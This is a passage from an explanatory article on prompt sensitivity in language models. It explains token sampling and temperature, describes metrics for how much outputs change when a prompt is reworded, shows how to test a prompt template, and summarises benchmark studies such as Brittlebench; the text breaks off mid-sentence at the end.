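# Prompt Sensitivity and the Cost of Searching for a Prompt That Works

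## Prompts, language-model tools and what prompt sensitivity means

Prompt sensitivity is how much a large language model's output changes when someone alters a request without altering the task. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The prompt is all the text given to the model, including the instruction, any examples and the material to work on. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) defines sensitivity as how strongly the output depends on the prompt's exact wording. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the changes to the prompt are subtle and do not affect its meaning.

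Suppose an employee at a kitchen appliance shop wants to sort complaints by urgency so that her colleagues answer the pressing ones first. One customer writes that the dishwasher delivered on Monday leaks, that he has shut off the water, that the floor is wet and that nobody picks up the phone. The employee pastes this into a chat window under the instruction "Rate the urgency of this complaint: high, medium or low." and gets "High". A colleague pastes the same complaint under "How urgent is this complaint? Answer high, medium or low." and gets "Medium".

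The employee might also have got "Medium" by sending her own prompt a second time, so the wording may not be the cause. The reason lies in how a model produces a word.

### How a model turns a prompt into an answer

A language model works on numbers, so a component called the tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens and replaces each with a numeric ID. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. A model's vocabulary, the full list of tokens it can use, usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). A misspelling such as "urgancy" usually breaks into different tokens from "urgency". Tokenizers also differ between models. The same text can take up to about 35% more tokens on recent Claude Opus models than on older ones, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Opus 5.

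The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The calculation draws on all the tokens already present, so a stray comma in the prompt feeds into the scores along with everything else. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature, the probability of that token is

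$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose, to keep the sum short, that the vocabulary held only four tokens, "High", "Medium", "Low" and "Unclear", and that for the dishwasher complaint their scores were 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. (The scores come from a worked example by Hydari and Iqbal, in which the four tokens are actions open to a customer-support agent.) At a temperature of 1 the four exponentials are 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37. They add up to about 19.13, and "High" gets 12.18 / 19.13, or 0.637. Other temperatures spread the same scores differently:

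| Temperature | High | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

The last step is to pick a token. In sampling, the software does this by drawing a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.637 gives "High", one from there to 0.839 gives "Medium", and higher numbers give the remaining tokens. If the employee sent the identical prompt a hundred times, she could expect a label other than "High" about 36 times. At a temperature of 0.5 the figure would be about 13, and at 2 about 55. Getting different outputs from the same prompt on the same model is called run-to-run variation.

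The process can stop there for a one-word label. For a longer reply, the software appends the chosen token to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again for the next position. A single different token early in a reply therefore changes the input to every later step, so two replies that start alike can make different recommendations. Many current models also write reasoning before they answer, often hidden from the user. That reasoning consists of tokens too, so even a one-word label may follow a long series of draws.

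Lowering the temperature to zero removes the random draw, since the software then takes the highest-scoring token every time, but it does not guarantee identical output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the remaining variation to rounding combined with changes in batch size. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process many people's requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the chips add numbers. How busy the server is can therefore shift the scores very slightly, which is enough to swap two tokens that are nearly tied.

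Many users could not set the temperature to zero anyway. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, Anthropic rejects requests with a non-default temperature. Its guide adds that a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting unless they have turned off the model's reasoning, and reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in that family.

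Suppose first that the two colleagues' wordings led to exactly the same probabilities, those in the row for temperature 1. A single run of each would still produce different labels about 53% of the time, so one run of each is almost useless for comparing the wordings.

Suppose instead that the colleague's wording changed the scores to 1.6 for "High" and 1.8 for "Medium" and left the other two unchanged. "Medium" would then have a probability of 0.43 against 0.35 for "High", and the model would choose it even at temperature zero. This change in the probabilities is prompt sensitivity, whereas run-to-run variation comes from repeated draws on one fixed set of probabilities. Telling the two apart requires sending each wording several times and comparing the spread of answers. Researchers have several formulas for the size of the difference between wordings, some based on the final answers and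 some on the underlying probabilities.

### Chat requests, prompt templates and system prompts

The employee's first attempt was a one-off chat request. She typed an instruction, pasted in a complaint and read the answer. If she disliked it, she could reword the instruction and try again, so a bad wording affected only one complaint.

With hundreds of complaints a week she would want something reusable. A prompt template is a fixed wording with gaps that software fills with new material at each use; Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, describe it as static text combined with dynamic placeholders. Hers might read:

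> You sort complaints for a shop that sells kitchen appliances. Rate the urgency of the complaint below as high, medium or low. Reply with one word. Complaint: {complaint_text}

The part in curly brackets is the gap. The rest contains several of the components Mao and colleagues use to classify templates: a role for the model (it sorts complaints for a shop), a directive (rate the urgency) and a constraint on the answer's form (one word). Longer templates may also have background information, worked examples or steps to follow in order.

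The wording of a prompt matters more in a template because it is reused. Suppose one phrase causes a wrong label for one complaint in fifty. An employee using that phrase in a chat window would probably never notice. In a template applied to 400 complaints a week, it would produce eight wrong labels a week until somebody traced them back to the phrase.

The third arrangement is a finished tool. The shop might buy complaint-handling software that shows staff only a text box. The maker has written a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the software places before whatever the user types. Companies use different names for these instructions, and OpenAI calls them a "developer message". OpenAI's guide for developers, *Prompt engineering*, compares this message to the definition of a function in a computer program, and the user's messages to the arguments passed to it. OpenAI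 also advises developers to put overall tone and role in the system message, and task-specific details and examples in the user messages.

All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, which may also contain the earlier conversation, documents the software has looked up, and results from other programs. The employee sees only the sentence she typed. If she types it into two different tools, she sends two different prompts. The same can happen in one tool on two different days if the maker has revised the system prompt in between. When the labels come out wrong, she can reword only her own part. The maker can edit the system prompt but cannot foresee how every user will phrase a request.

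### Three kinds of edit

Whether a change in output is a fault or the right result depends on why someone edited the prompt. The table starts from the employee's original instruction, "Rate the urgency of this complaint: high, medium or low."

| Edit | New wording | Right effect on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning-preserving change | "Rate the urgancy of this complaint: high, medium or low." | None |
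| | "How urgent is this complaint? Answer high, medium or low." | None |
| | The original words, with each of the three labels on its own line | None |
| Added information | The original, plus "High means that someone could get hurt or that water, gas or fire is causing damage now." | The label should follow the definition |
| | The original, plus "We answer high the same day, medium within three days and low within two weeks." | The label should fit the deadlines |
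| Changed task | "Rate how angry this customer sounds: high, medium or low." | The label should describe anger |
| | "Rate the urgency of this complaint: high or low." | "Medium" should no longer occur |

Meaning-preserving changes are edits that leave the correct answer the same, and researchers who study sensitivity make them deliberately. The edits in *Brittlebench* (2026), a framework for testing how well models cope with such noise, include typos, split or merged words, extra spaces, paraphrases and padding. Liu and Chu also replace single words with synonyms and randomly change the case of letters. Strictly speaking, prompt sensitivity concerns only edits of this kind.

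Added information is a different matter because the original instruction was an underspecified prompt, meaning it left out something needed to tell the wanted result from other plausible ones. The shop never defined "urgent". The leaking dishwasher could reasonably count as high, because the customer has a wet floor and cannot reach anyone, or as medium, because he has shut off the water and the damage has stopped. Once the employee adds the definition about damage happening now, medium becomes the better answer, and a model that still returned "High" would be failing to use the definition.

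A tiny edit to a prompt can change the task, and the right answer may then be entirely different. Ismailov and Asanova (2025) argue in *Small Edits, Big Consequences* that robustness should be selective for this reason. A model should ignore a typo or a stray comma but respond to a swapped quantifier (their example is "max" for "min") or a missing negation. The number of characters changed doesn't show whether the task has changed. If the employee asks for a list of complaints that are urgent, and then adds the word "not" before "urgent", the model must list the other complaints instead.

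Low prompt sensitivity does not by itself make a tool useful. A tool that labelled every complaint "medium" would be useless, even though it would have no prompt sensitivity.

These edits are not always easy to tell apart. Ismailov and Asanova treat replacing a common word with an obscure technical one as a grey zone, where it is unclear how much the change should matter. Swapping everyday words can be just as ambiguous. A complaints department may distinguish "severity" from "urgency", though many people would accept them as synonyms. A £4,000 overcharge that the bank will reverse on Friday is severe, but nobody needs to act on it today. Whether the swap preserves the meaning therefore depends on the office. If the model's answer changes, a researcher who counts the swap as a harmless paraphrase will record sensitivity, while another would see a sensible response to a new question.

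Deleting words causes similar trouble. Deleting "please" from a prompt removes no instructions, but deleting "high, medium or low" leaves the form of the answer unspecified. As the title of *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) suggests, what a prompt omits can matter as much as how the rest is phrased. People also make several edits at once. An employee who rewrites a disappointing prompt will often rephrase it and add a definition, and if the labels improve, she can't tell which edit was responsible.

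### From sensitivity to cost

Finding a prompt that works takes effort because the employee cannot tell by looking at two equivalent wordings which one will give the right labels. She has to try one, check the result and revise, and checking a label means reading the complaint, which is the work she wanted to hand over. A wrong label may come from an unlucky draw, from the phrasing, or from a definition she never supplied. Each needs a different fix, and she cannot tell the cause from the label alone. So she sends a further prompt for the same complaint (re-prompting), or works through a series of alternative wordings until one gives acceptable labels (prompt search). Each new wording can also shift the scores for every complaint, so she has to recheck labels that were right before. Professionals face much the same problem. Mao and colleagues describe the design of templates as heavily dependent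 on individual expertise and trial and error, and OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* calls prompting "a mix of art and science" because the output is not deterministic.

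## How sensitivity to wording is measured

Researchers measure prompt sensitivity by giving a model the same test items under several wordings of the prompt and comparing the results. An item is a question or piece of material with a known right answer, such as a complaint that staff have already labelled. A benchmark is a published set of items, and accuracy is the share of items the model gets right.

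### Comparing average scores

The simplest measure is the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst wording. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, call this gap the performance spread. They varied only the layout, such as whether a colon or a line break followed the word "Answer", and sampled ten layouts for each of 53 tasks. A model that scored 84% with its best layout and 76% with its worst would have a spread of 8 points.

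The spread depends on the number of wordings tried. Adding a wording can widen it but never narrow it, so Sclar and colleagues treat their figures from ten layouts as a lower bound. But chance also inflates the spread. Suppose every answer has an 80% chance of being right whatever the wording. On 100 items, the accuracy of a single run then has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. The best and worst of ten such runs would differ by about 12 points on average, even though the wording has no effect.

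The standard deviation of accuracy across wordings uses every score, not just the highest and lowest. Scores of 76, 80, 80, 80 and 84 have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, while scores of 76, 76, 80, 84 and 84 have a standard deviation of 4.0, though both sets have a spread of 8. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) used the standard deviation to check benchmarks' official instructions. On seven of ten simple language tasks, the model Alpaca-13B's score with the official instruction was more than one standard deviation above its average over all paraphrases.

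A standard deviation can still obscure one very bad wording among many good ones. PromptEval, the method in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), therefore estimates the whole distribution of scores across templates from a limited number of answers. A developer can then find, for example, the accuracy that only the worst 5% of templates fall below.

People who use benchmarks to choose a model care more about whether the order of the models changes. Kendall's $W$ measures this. If $m$ wordings each rank $n$ models, and $R_i$ is the sum of the ranks of model $i$, then

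$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

$W$ is 1 when every wording ranks the models in the same order, and it approaches 0 as the rankings agree less. Mizrahi and colleagues found values from 0.27 to 0.87 over 25 tasks. In 15 of those tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases ranked most pairs of models in opposite orders. They tested each template on only 100 items, where a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so some of the ranking changes among closely matched models might not recur on another 100 items.

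$W$ also doesn't measure the size of a change in scores. If a typo lowered every model's score by 20 points, $W$ would still be 1, yet a trivial rewording could lower $W$ by swapping the ranks of two models a tenth of a point apart. And because $W$ describes a group of models, it doesn't help an employee who wants to know how sensitive her own model is.

### Comparing answers to the same item

A new wording may fix ten items and break ten others, leaving the average where it was. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, avoid this by comparing wordings within each item. If $Y(p)$ is the score under wording $p$, the sensitivity of one item to $n$ wordings is

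$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |Y(p_i)-Y(p_j)|}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Zhuo and colleagues' PromptSensiScore is the average of $S$ over all items. When answers are scored right or wrong, an item's $S$ is the share of pairs of wordings whose scores differ. They used 12 wordings, which make 66 pairs, so an item that the model gets right under 11 wordings and wrong under one has an $S$ of 11/66, or 0.17. They regard a PromptSensiScore below 0.1 as high robustness. A model could score just under 0.1 while failing under one wording on nearly six items in ten, which may be too many for a shop sorting urgent complaints. Liu and Chu still used the score, with the same 12 templates, in 2026.

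*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes three accuracies that are easier to interpret: the share of items right under every wording, the average over wordings, and the share right under at least one. Adding wordings can never raise the first or lower the third, so neither means much without the number of wordings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) similarly found that the number of distinct answers models gave rose with each added paraphrase, up to the five it tested.

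Scoring only right and wrong conceals some changes too. A model that answers B to a question under every wording, and one that answers B, then C, then D, look equally stable if the right answer is A. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, use the model's probabilities instead. Let $y_j$ be the reply to wording $x_j$, and $L_j$ its length in tokens. For each pair of different wordings, they calculate

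$$d_{ij} = \frac{\left|\log P(y_j\mid x_i)-\log P(y_j\mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}$$

This is the per-token change in a reply's log-probability when another wording replaces the one that produced the reply. Their index for one request, $\psi$, is the average of $d_{ij}$ over all such pairs, taken in both directions. In the dishwasher complaint, if each label is treated as one token, the employee's wording gave "High" a probability of 0.637 and "Medium" 0.202, while the colleague's gave them 0.352 and 0.429. The most likely replies are therefore "High" for the employee's wording and "Medium" for the colleague's. The two values of $d$ are 0.59 and 0.76, and $\psi$ is their average, 0.68. If the colleague's wording had only lowered "High" to 0.45 and left it the most likely label, both wordings would have produced the same label, but $\psi$ would still have been 0.35.

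POSIX does not measure whether answers are correct, so a model that gives the same wrong answer with the same confidence every time scores zero, the best possible score. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that two replies with the same meaning but different wording can also have very different probabilities. Calculating POSIX also requires the probability of a reply under a prompt that did not produce it, which a chat window does not display.

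### Splitting the variance into three parts

Averages, items and repeated runs fit together in one equation. Let $Y$ be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its variance is $E[Y^2]-(E[Y])^2$. For any other variable $X$, adding and subtracting $E[(E[Y\mid X])^2]$ and regrouping gives the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid X])+E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)]$$

The first term is the variance between the group averages, and the second is the average variance inside the groups. An appendix to *Brittlebench* applies the law twice. Let $D$ be the item, $P$ the wording and $R$ the run. Grouping answers by item and wording together separates out run-to-run variation:

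$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_{D,P}(E_R[Y\mid D,P])+E_{D,P}[\mathrm{Var}_R(Y\mid D,P)]$$

Grouping the first term by item then splits it again, which leaves three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D(E_{P,R}[Y\mid D])}_{\text{between items}}+\underbrace{E_D[\mathrm{Var}_P(E_R[Y\mid D,P])]}_{\text{between wordings of one item}}+\underbrace{E_{D,P}[\mathrm{Var}_R(Y\mid D,P)]}_{\text{between runs}}$$

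The brittleness score is the share of the total variance that arises within items when their wording changes. For a model tested on several benchmarks, *Brittlebench* adds up the within-item variance across all of them and divides it by their total variance.

Suppose two models always give the same answer to the same prompt, and each scores 80% under each of five wordings. One, the Fixed model, gets the same 80% of items right under every wording. The other, the Rotating model, fails on a different fifth of the items under each wording, so it gets each item right under four wordings and wrong under one.

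Both models have a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. In the Fixed model, each item's average is either 1 or 0, so all of the variance lies between items. In the Rotating model, every item averages 0.8, so all of the variance lies within items.

| Measure | Fixed | Rotating |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under each wording | 80% | 80% |
| Spread and standard deviation | 0 | 0 |
| Variance between items | 0.16 | 0 |
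| Variance within items | 0 | 0.16 |
| Brittleness score | 0 | 1 |
| PromptSensiScore | 0 | 0.4 |
| Right under all five wordings | 80% | 0% |
| Right under at least one | 80% | 100% |

Rewording a request doesn't help with the Fixed model, but with the Rotating model, a different wording would correct any wrong answer that the user noticed.

The brittleness score also has a weakness, because it is a ratio. If a model gets 990 of 1,000 items right under all five wordings and the other ten right under four, its accuracy is 99.8% and its PromptSensiScore is only 0.004. But its brittleness score is 0.80, since nearly all of its tiny variance comes from those ten items. A brittleness score should therefore be reported with the accuracy or the total variance.

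### Why one run per wording is not enough

Suppose a model ignores wording altogether but gets each answer right with a probability of 0.8. If a researcher runs each of five wordings once, items will still flip between right and wrong. On average, 0.128 of the 0.16 variance will appear within items, so the model will get a brittleness score of about 0.8 despite having no prompt sensitivity. *Brittlebench* used one run per wording, so it describes its figures as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

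Running each wording several times makes it possible to correct for chance variation. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), which compares models' verdicts across paraphrases, takes the variance between the paraphrases' observed rates and subtracts the variance expected from chance alone. If each wording gets $n$ runs and the average rate is $p$, the variance expected from chance is $p(1-p)/n$. Suppose the employee runs five wordings ten times each on one complaint, and the model answers "High" in 9, 8, 8, 7 and 9 of the ten runs. The variance of those rates is 0.007, less than the 0.015 expected from chance, so the estimated effect of wording is zero. If the counts are instead 10, 10, 9, 3 and 9, the variance is 0.087. Subtracting 0.015 leaves 0.072, which is a standard deviation of 27 percentage points between wordings.

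Runs need to be repeated even when the temperature is set to zero. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran 10 reasoning strategies and 12 models 30 times on each of six tasks. Where they varied the temperature, scores varied about as much at zero as at 0.7, and sometimes more. On a set of multi-step questions, the top strategy beat the runner-up in only 77% of paired runs.

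Some researchers now measure this noise before they compare results. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of how well models count objects in images, ran every model three times in each condition. The pooled standard deviation was 0.70 points, so the paper treats two single runs as different only if their scores are at least 1.93 points apart. The standard deviation ranged from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra in one condition to 2.47 for Kimi K3 in another, so a threshold calculated for one model may be badly wrong for another.

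*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on a coding benchmark, meaning that 59% to 95% of the variance lay between problems. Repeated runs reduce only the remaining variance, so even unlimited repeats would cut the variance of a model's average score by 41% at a correlation of 0.59 and by 5% at 0.95.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that repeats usually help a great deal. They help because the models were compared on the same questions, which cancels most of the variation in difficulty. On 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points before the gap is statistically significant. Comparing them question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeats as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Repeats are worthwhile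 for comparing two wordings of a prompt for the same reason, provided both are run on the same items.

### How prompt, model and chance divide the variance in a creative task

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) compared these sources of variation in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to suggest uses for a plastic bottle. This is a version of the Alternate Uses Task, a standard psychological test of creativity. They wrote ten prompts and ran each 100 times on every model in December 2025, at the providers' default settings, for a total of 12,000 replies.

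One prompt was the baseline. Five used known prompting strategies: giving an example, suggesting fields to think about, warning against generic ideas, asking for step-by-step thought, and telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. The last four made smaller changes to phrasing, format, order and spelling. Software scored the originality of each idea from 1 to 5 and averaged the scores over the reply. Fluency was the number of valid ideas. For model $m$, prompt $p$ and run $r$, the statistical model was

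$$Y_{mpr}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_p+(\alpha\beta)_{mp}+\epsilon_{mpr}$$

The terms after the overall mean $\mu$ stand for the model, the prompt, the tendency of particular prompts to suit particular models, and the variation between runs of one prompt on one model. Their shares of the variance, with 95% confidence intervals where the study gives them, were:

| Source | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
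| Model | 40.94% (40.25–41.60) | 51.25% (47.05–54.73) |
| Prompt | 36.43% (35.82–37.14) | 4.22% (3.96–4.52) |
| Model and prompt together | 12.07% (11.69–12.65) | 10.8% (remainder) |
| Repeated runs | 10.56% (9.96–10.94) | 33.70% (29.29–38.53) |

The share due to repeated runs is between about 10% and 34%, depending on the measure. For fluency, it is eight times the share due to the prompt. GPT-5.1 gave an average of 216 ideas in reply to the baseline, with a standard deviation of 132, so one reply is a poor guide to how many ideas the next will contain. The share for originality would probably be higher if it were measured on single ideas, because averaging over a whole reply removes much of the random variation.

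Most of the 36% for prompts comes from the strategies, which added instructions, so it does not measure prompt sensitivity in the strict sense. The creative persona averaged 3.89 for originality, compared with 3.49 for the baseline and 3.48 for the version full of typos. The average scores of the baseline and the four minor variations have only about a seventh of the variance found among all ten prompts. Even some of the "minor" changes added information. The rephrased version, which scored highest of the four at 3.63, asked for ideas "that go beyond typical uses".

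The effect of a prompt also varied by model. The persona raised Grok 4.1's score from 3.52 to 4.39, but Llama 3.3 70B's only from 3.39 to 3.51. Grok ranked first among the 12 models with the persona and 11th with another prompt.

The narrow confidence intervals reflect only the resampling of runs, and a different set of ten prompts could give quite different shares. Haase and colleagues note that they used a single object, never asked for a particular number of ideas, and could not separate a model's effect from that of its provider's default settings. They suggest that a user who dislikes a reply try the same prompt again before rewriting it. They recommend at least 50 runs to capture how good the best replies can get.

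### Testing one's own prompt

The employee can test her complaint template with a small pilot and then decide where more effort would help. These numbers are a reasonable start, though no set suits every task.

1. **Items.** Draw 30 past complaints at random and have staff agree on the right labels before anyone sees the model's. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also used a 30-item pilot in a test on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions.
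2. **Wordings.** Write five, including the current one. Messing requires all variants to keep the same task, inserted material, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. A language model can write more: *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, used one to produce up to ten versions of each question.
3. **Repeats.** Run each complaint three times under each wording, in a fresh conversation every time. That makes 450 runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also uses three, because nobody can calculate the noise from a single run.
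4. **Errors.** Read a sample of the wrong answers before calculating anything. One of Messing's five MMLU prompts omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies got cut off. Counting those as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.
5. **Variance.** For each complaint and wording, let $p$ be the share of the three runs that were right. The average of $1.5\,p(1-p)$ estimates the variance between runs. For each complaint, calculate the variance of its five values of $p$, average this over the complaints, and subtract a third of the run variance. The result estimates the variance between wordings.

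How much she should expand the test depends on what she wants to learn. To compare two wordings, she should run both on the same complaints and count the complaints that only one wording gets right. If these make up a share $q$ of the $N$ complaints, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly $\sqrt{q/N}$. With 10% disagreement, she can detect a difference of about 6 points using 100 complaints, or about 3 points using 400.

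To estimate how well the template works across reasonable wordings, she can use a formula that Messing adapts from educational testing. For one model at one temperature, with $N$ items, $W$ wordings and $R$ runs, it reduces to

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average})=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{W}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{wording}}}{NW}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NWR}$$

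The variance between wordings has two parts: shifts that affect all complaints alike, and effects specific to single complaints. Only adding wordings, not complaints, reduces the error from the shared shifts. Suppose the variance is 0.08 between complaints, 0.0004 from shared shifts, 0.04 from complaint-specific effects and 0.04 between repeated runs, with 120 labelled complaints and a budget of 600 runs. Running five wordings once each on every complaint gives a standard error of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for running one wording five times. On MMLU, Messing found that using the budget for three runs of each question produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on a pilot.

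*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) uses a pilot of 100 items and ten runs to choose the number of repeats. It increases the number until the variance between runs, divided by the number of repeats, is small compared with the variance between items.

These measurements assume that someone can tell for certain whether a label is right. For longer texts, developers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that scores the answers, and the choice of judge may matter more than the prompt. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%.

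## How large the effect is in recent models

The largest figures for prompt sensitivity come from models several generations old. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found a task on which two layouts of the same prompt gave LLaMA-2-13B accuracies 76 points apart. The median spread across tasks was much smaller, at 7.5 points for the LLaMA-2 and Falcon models and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, whose largest spread was 56 points.

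Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and collected about 6.5 million answers. When they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo which of two words was longer, it was right 4% of the time. Putting quotation marks around the words raised that to 70%. Replacing a comma with a colon in a question about rhymes raised the accuracy of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, from 8% to 85%.

They picked these pairs to illustrate large effects, so the pairs are not typical. Both questions offer only two answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. A score of 4% or 8% therefore suggests the models often replied in a form the scoring program did not accept.

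### Fifteen edits on eight models

Researchers at Meta, EPFL and Northeastern University tested eight newer models for *Brittlebench*, whose latest version dates from October 2026. Two were commercial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six were open-weight models, which anyone can download: three from Meta's Llama family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. They edited the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. They also ran two of the open-weight models on GSM8K (school maths problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

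The fifteen edits fall into four groups. Word-level edits are typos, deleted small words such as "of", split words, merged words, and two patterns of extra spaces. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase. In the fourth group, GPT-4o paraphrased each question by changing its vocabulary, changing its sentence structure, or without following a set rule. An LLM judge checked 2,400 questions with the four edits most likely to damage the meaning and found five that had lost something needed for the answer.

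The table shows the loss in percentage points under the most damaging edit in each group, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Accuracy before edits | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
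| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |
| Average | 70.4% | 8.1 | 8.8 | 3.9 | 1.1 |

These are the worst edits, so the losses in the table are larger than an ordinary edit would cause. Claude lost 6.5 points when the researchers scattered runs of up to ten spaces through the text, but 4.3 with typos, 1.9 with split or merged words, and only 0.2 with extra spaces around punctuation. The typo test was also severe. Each word had a 50% chance of damage, so a twelve-word question would typically contain about six misspelt words. For Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the researchers added typos, so someone who misspells one word in a template should expect a much smaller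 loss.

Seven of the eight models lost at most 1.2 points when the questions were paraphrased, and both Llama 3.1 models scored slightly higher. These results may make the models look slightly more robust than they are. *Brittlebench* raises the possibility that GPT-4o's paraphrases put questions into more standard language, which would make them easier. Rewordings by people in a hurry could lower scores more.

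GPT-5 is the exception. Every edit except padding lowered its score by at least 3.5 points. Extra spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.7 points, though they barely affected most of the other models. Because the losses depended so little on the edit, they may have some cause other than the wording, but one run per condition is not enough to tell. The losses also varied widely across benchmarks, and the 95% confidence interval for the paraphrase figure runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which is not how most people would use it for hard questions.

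Edits can also compound. On MMLU, some pairs of edits lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by as much as 45 points, far more than any single edit did.

A single edit changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure counts even a swap between two neighbours, such as the two 70B Llama models, whose averages are less than two points apart. Spearman's rank correlation better shows how large the changes were. It is 1 when two orders agree and around 0 when they are unrelated, and one swap of neighbours among six models lowers it to 0.94. With no worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation was 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation, equivalent to one or two such swaps, and 0.63, a substantial reshuffle, for line breaks at the ends of the prompt.

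The brittleness scores were about one half for most of the open-weight models and above a quarter for the two commercial ones. These are upper bounds, since each wording had only one run. A harsher set of edits would raise the scores. More than half of the variance arose within individual questions on MMLU and GPQA, but on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks, most of it came from differences in difficulty between questions.

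Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to write out its reasoning did little to protect its accuracy against typos, deleted small words and extra spaces in the prompt. These edits lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without written reasoning and by 2.38 points with it. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about four questions in a thousand. GPT-5 also rated the reasoning lower when the prompts contained these edits, and lower-rated reasoning was associated with more wrong answers.

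Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both commercial models, so the exact losses describe a generation that is already passing out of use.

### How much of the loss comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring rather than from the models. They tested four small open-weight models, plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks. For each benchmark they used twelve prompt templates, which varied the instruction, how the prompt asked for a reply, and details such as whether the options had letters or numbers.

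For multiple-choice questions, the open-weight models were scored in two ways. The conventional method takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so the model never writes a reply. In the other method, the model writes a reply and an LLM judge (Gemini 2.0 Flash) decides whether it matches the right answer.

The choice of method made an enormous difference. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, the conventional accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% across the twelve templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The rankings of the models also became steadier, though by no means equally on every benchmark:

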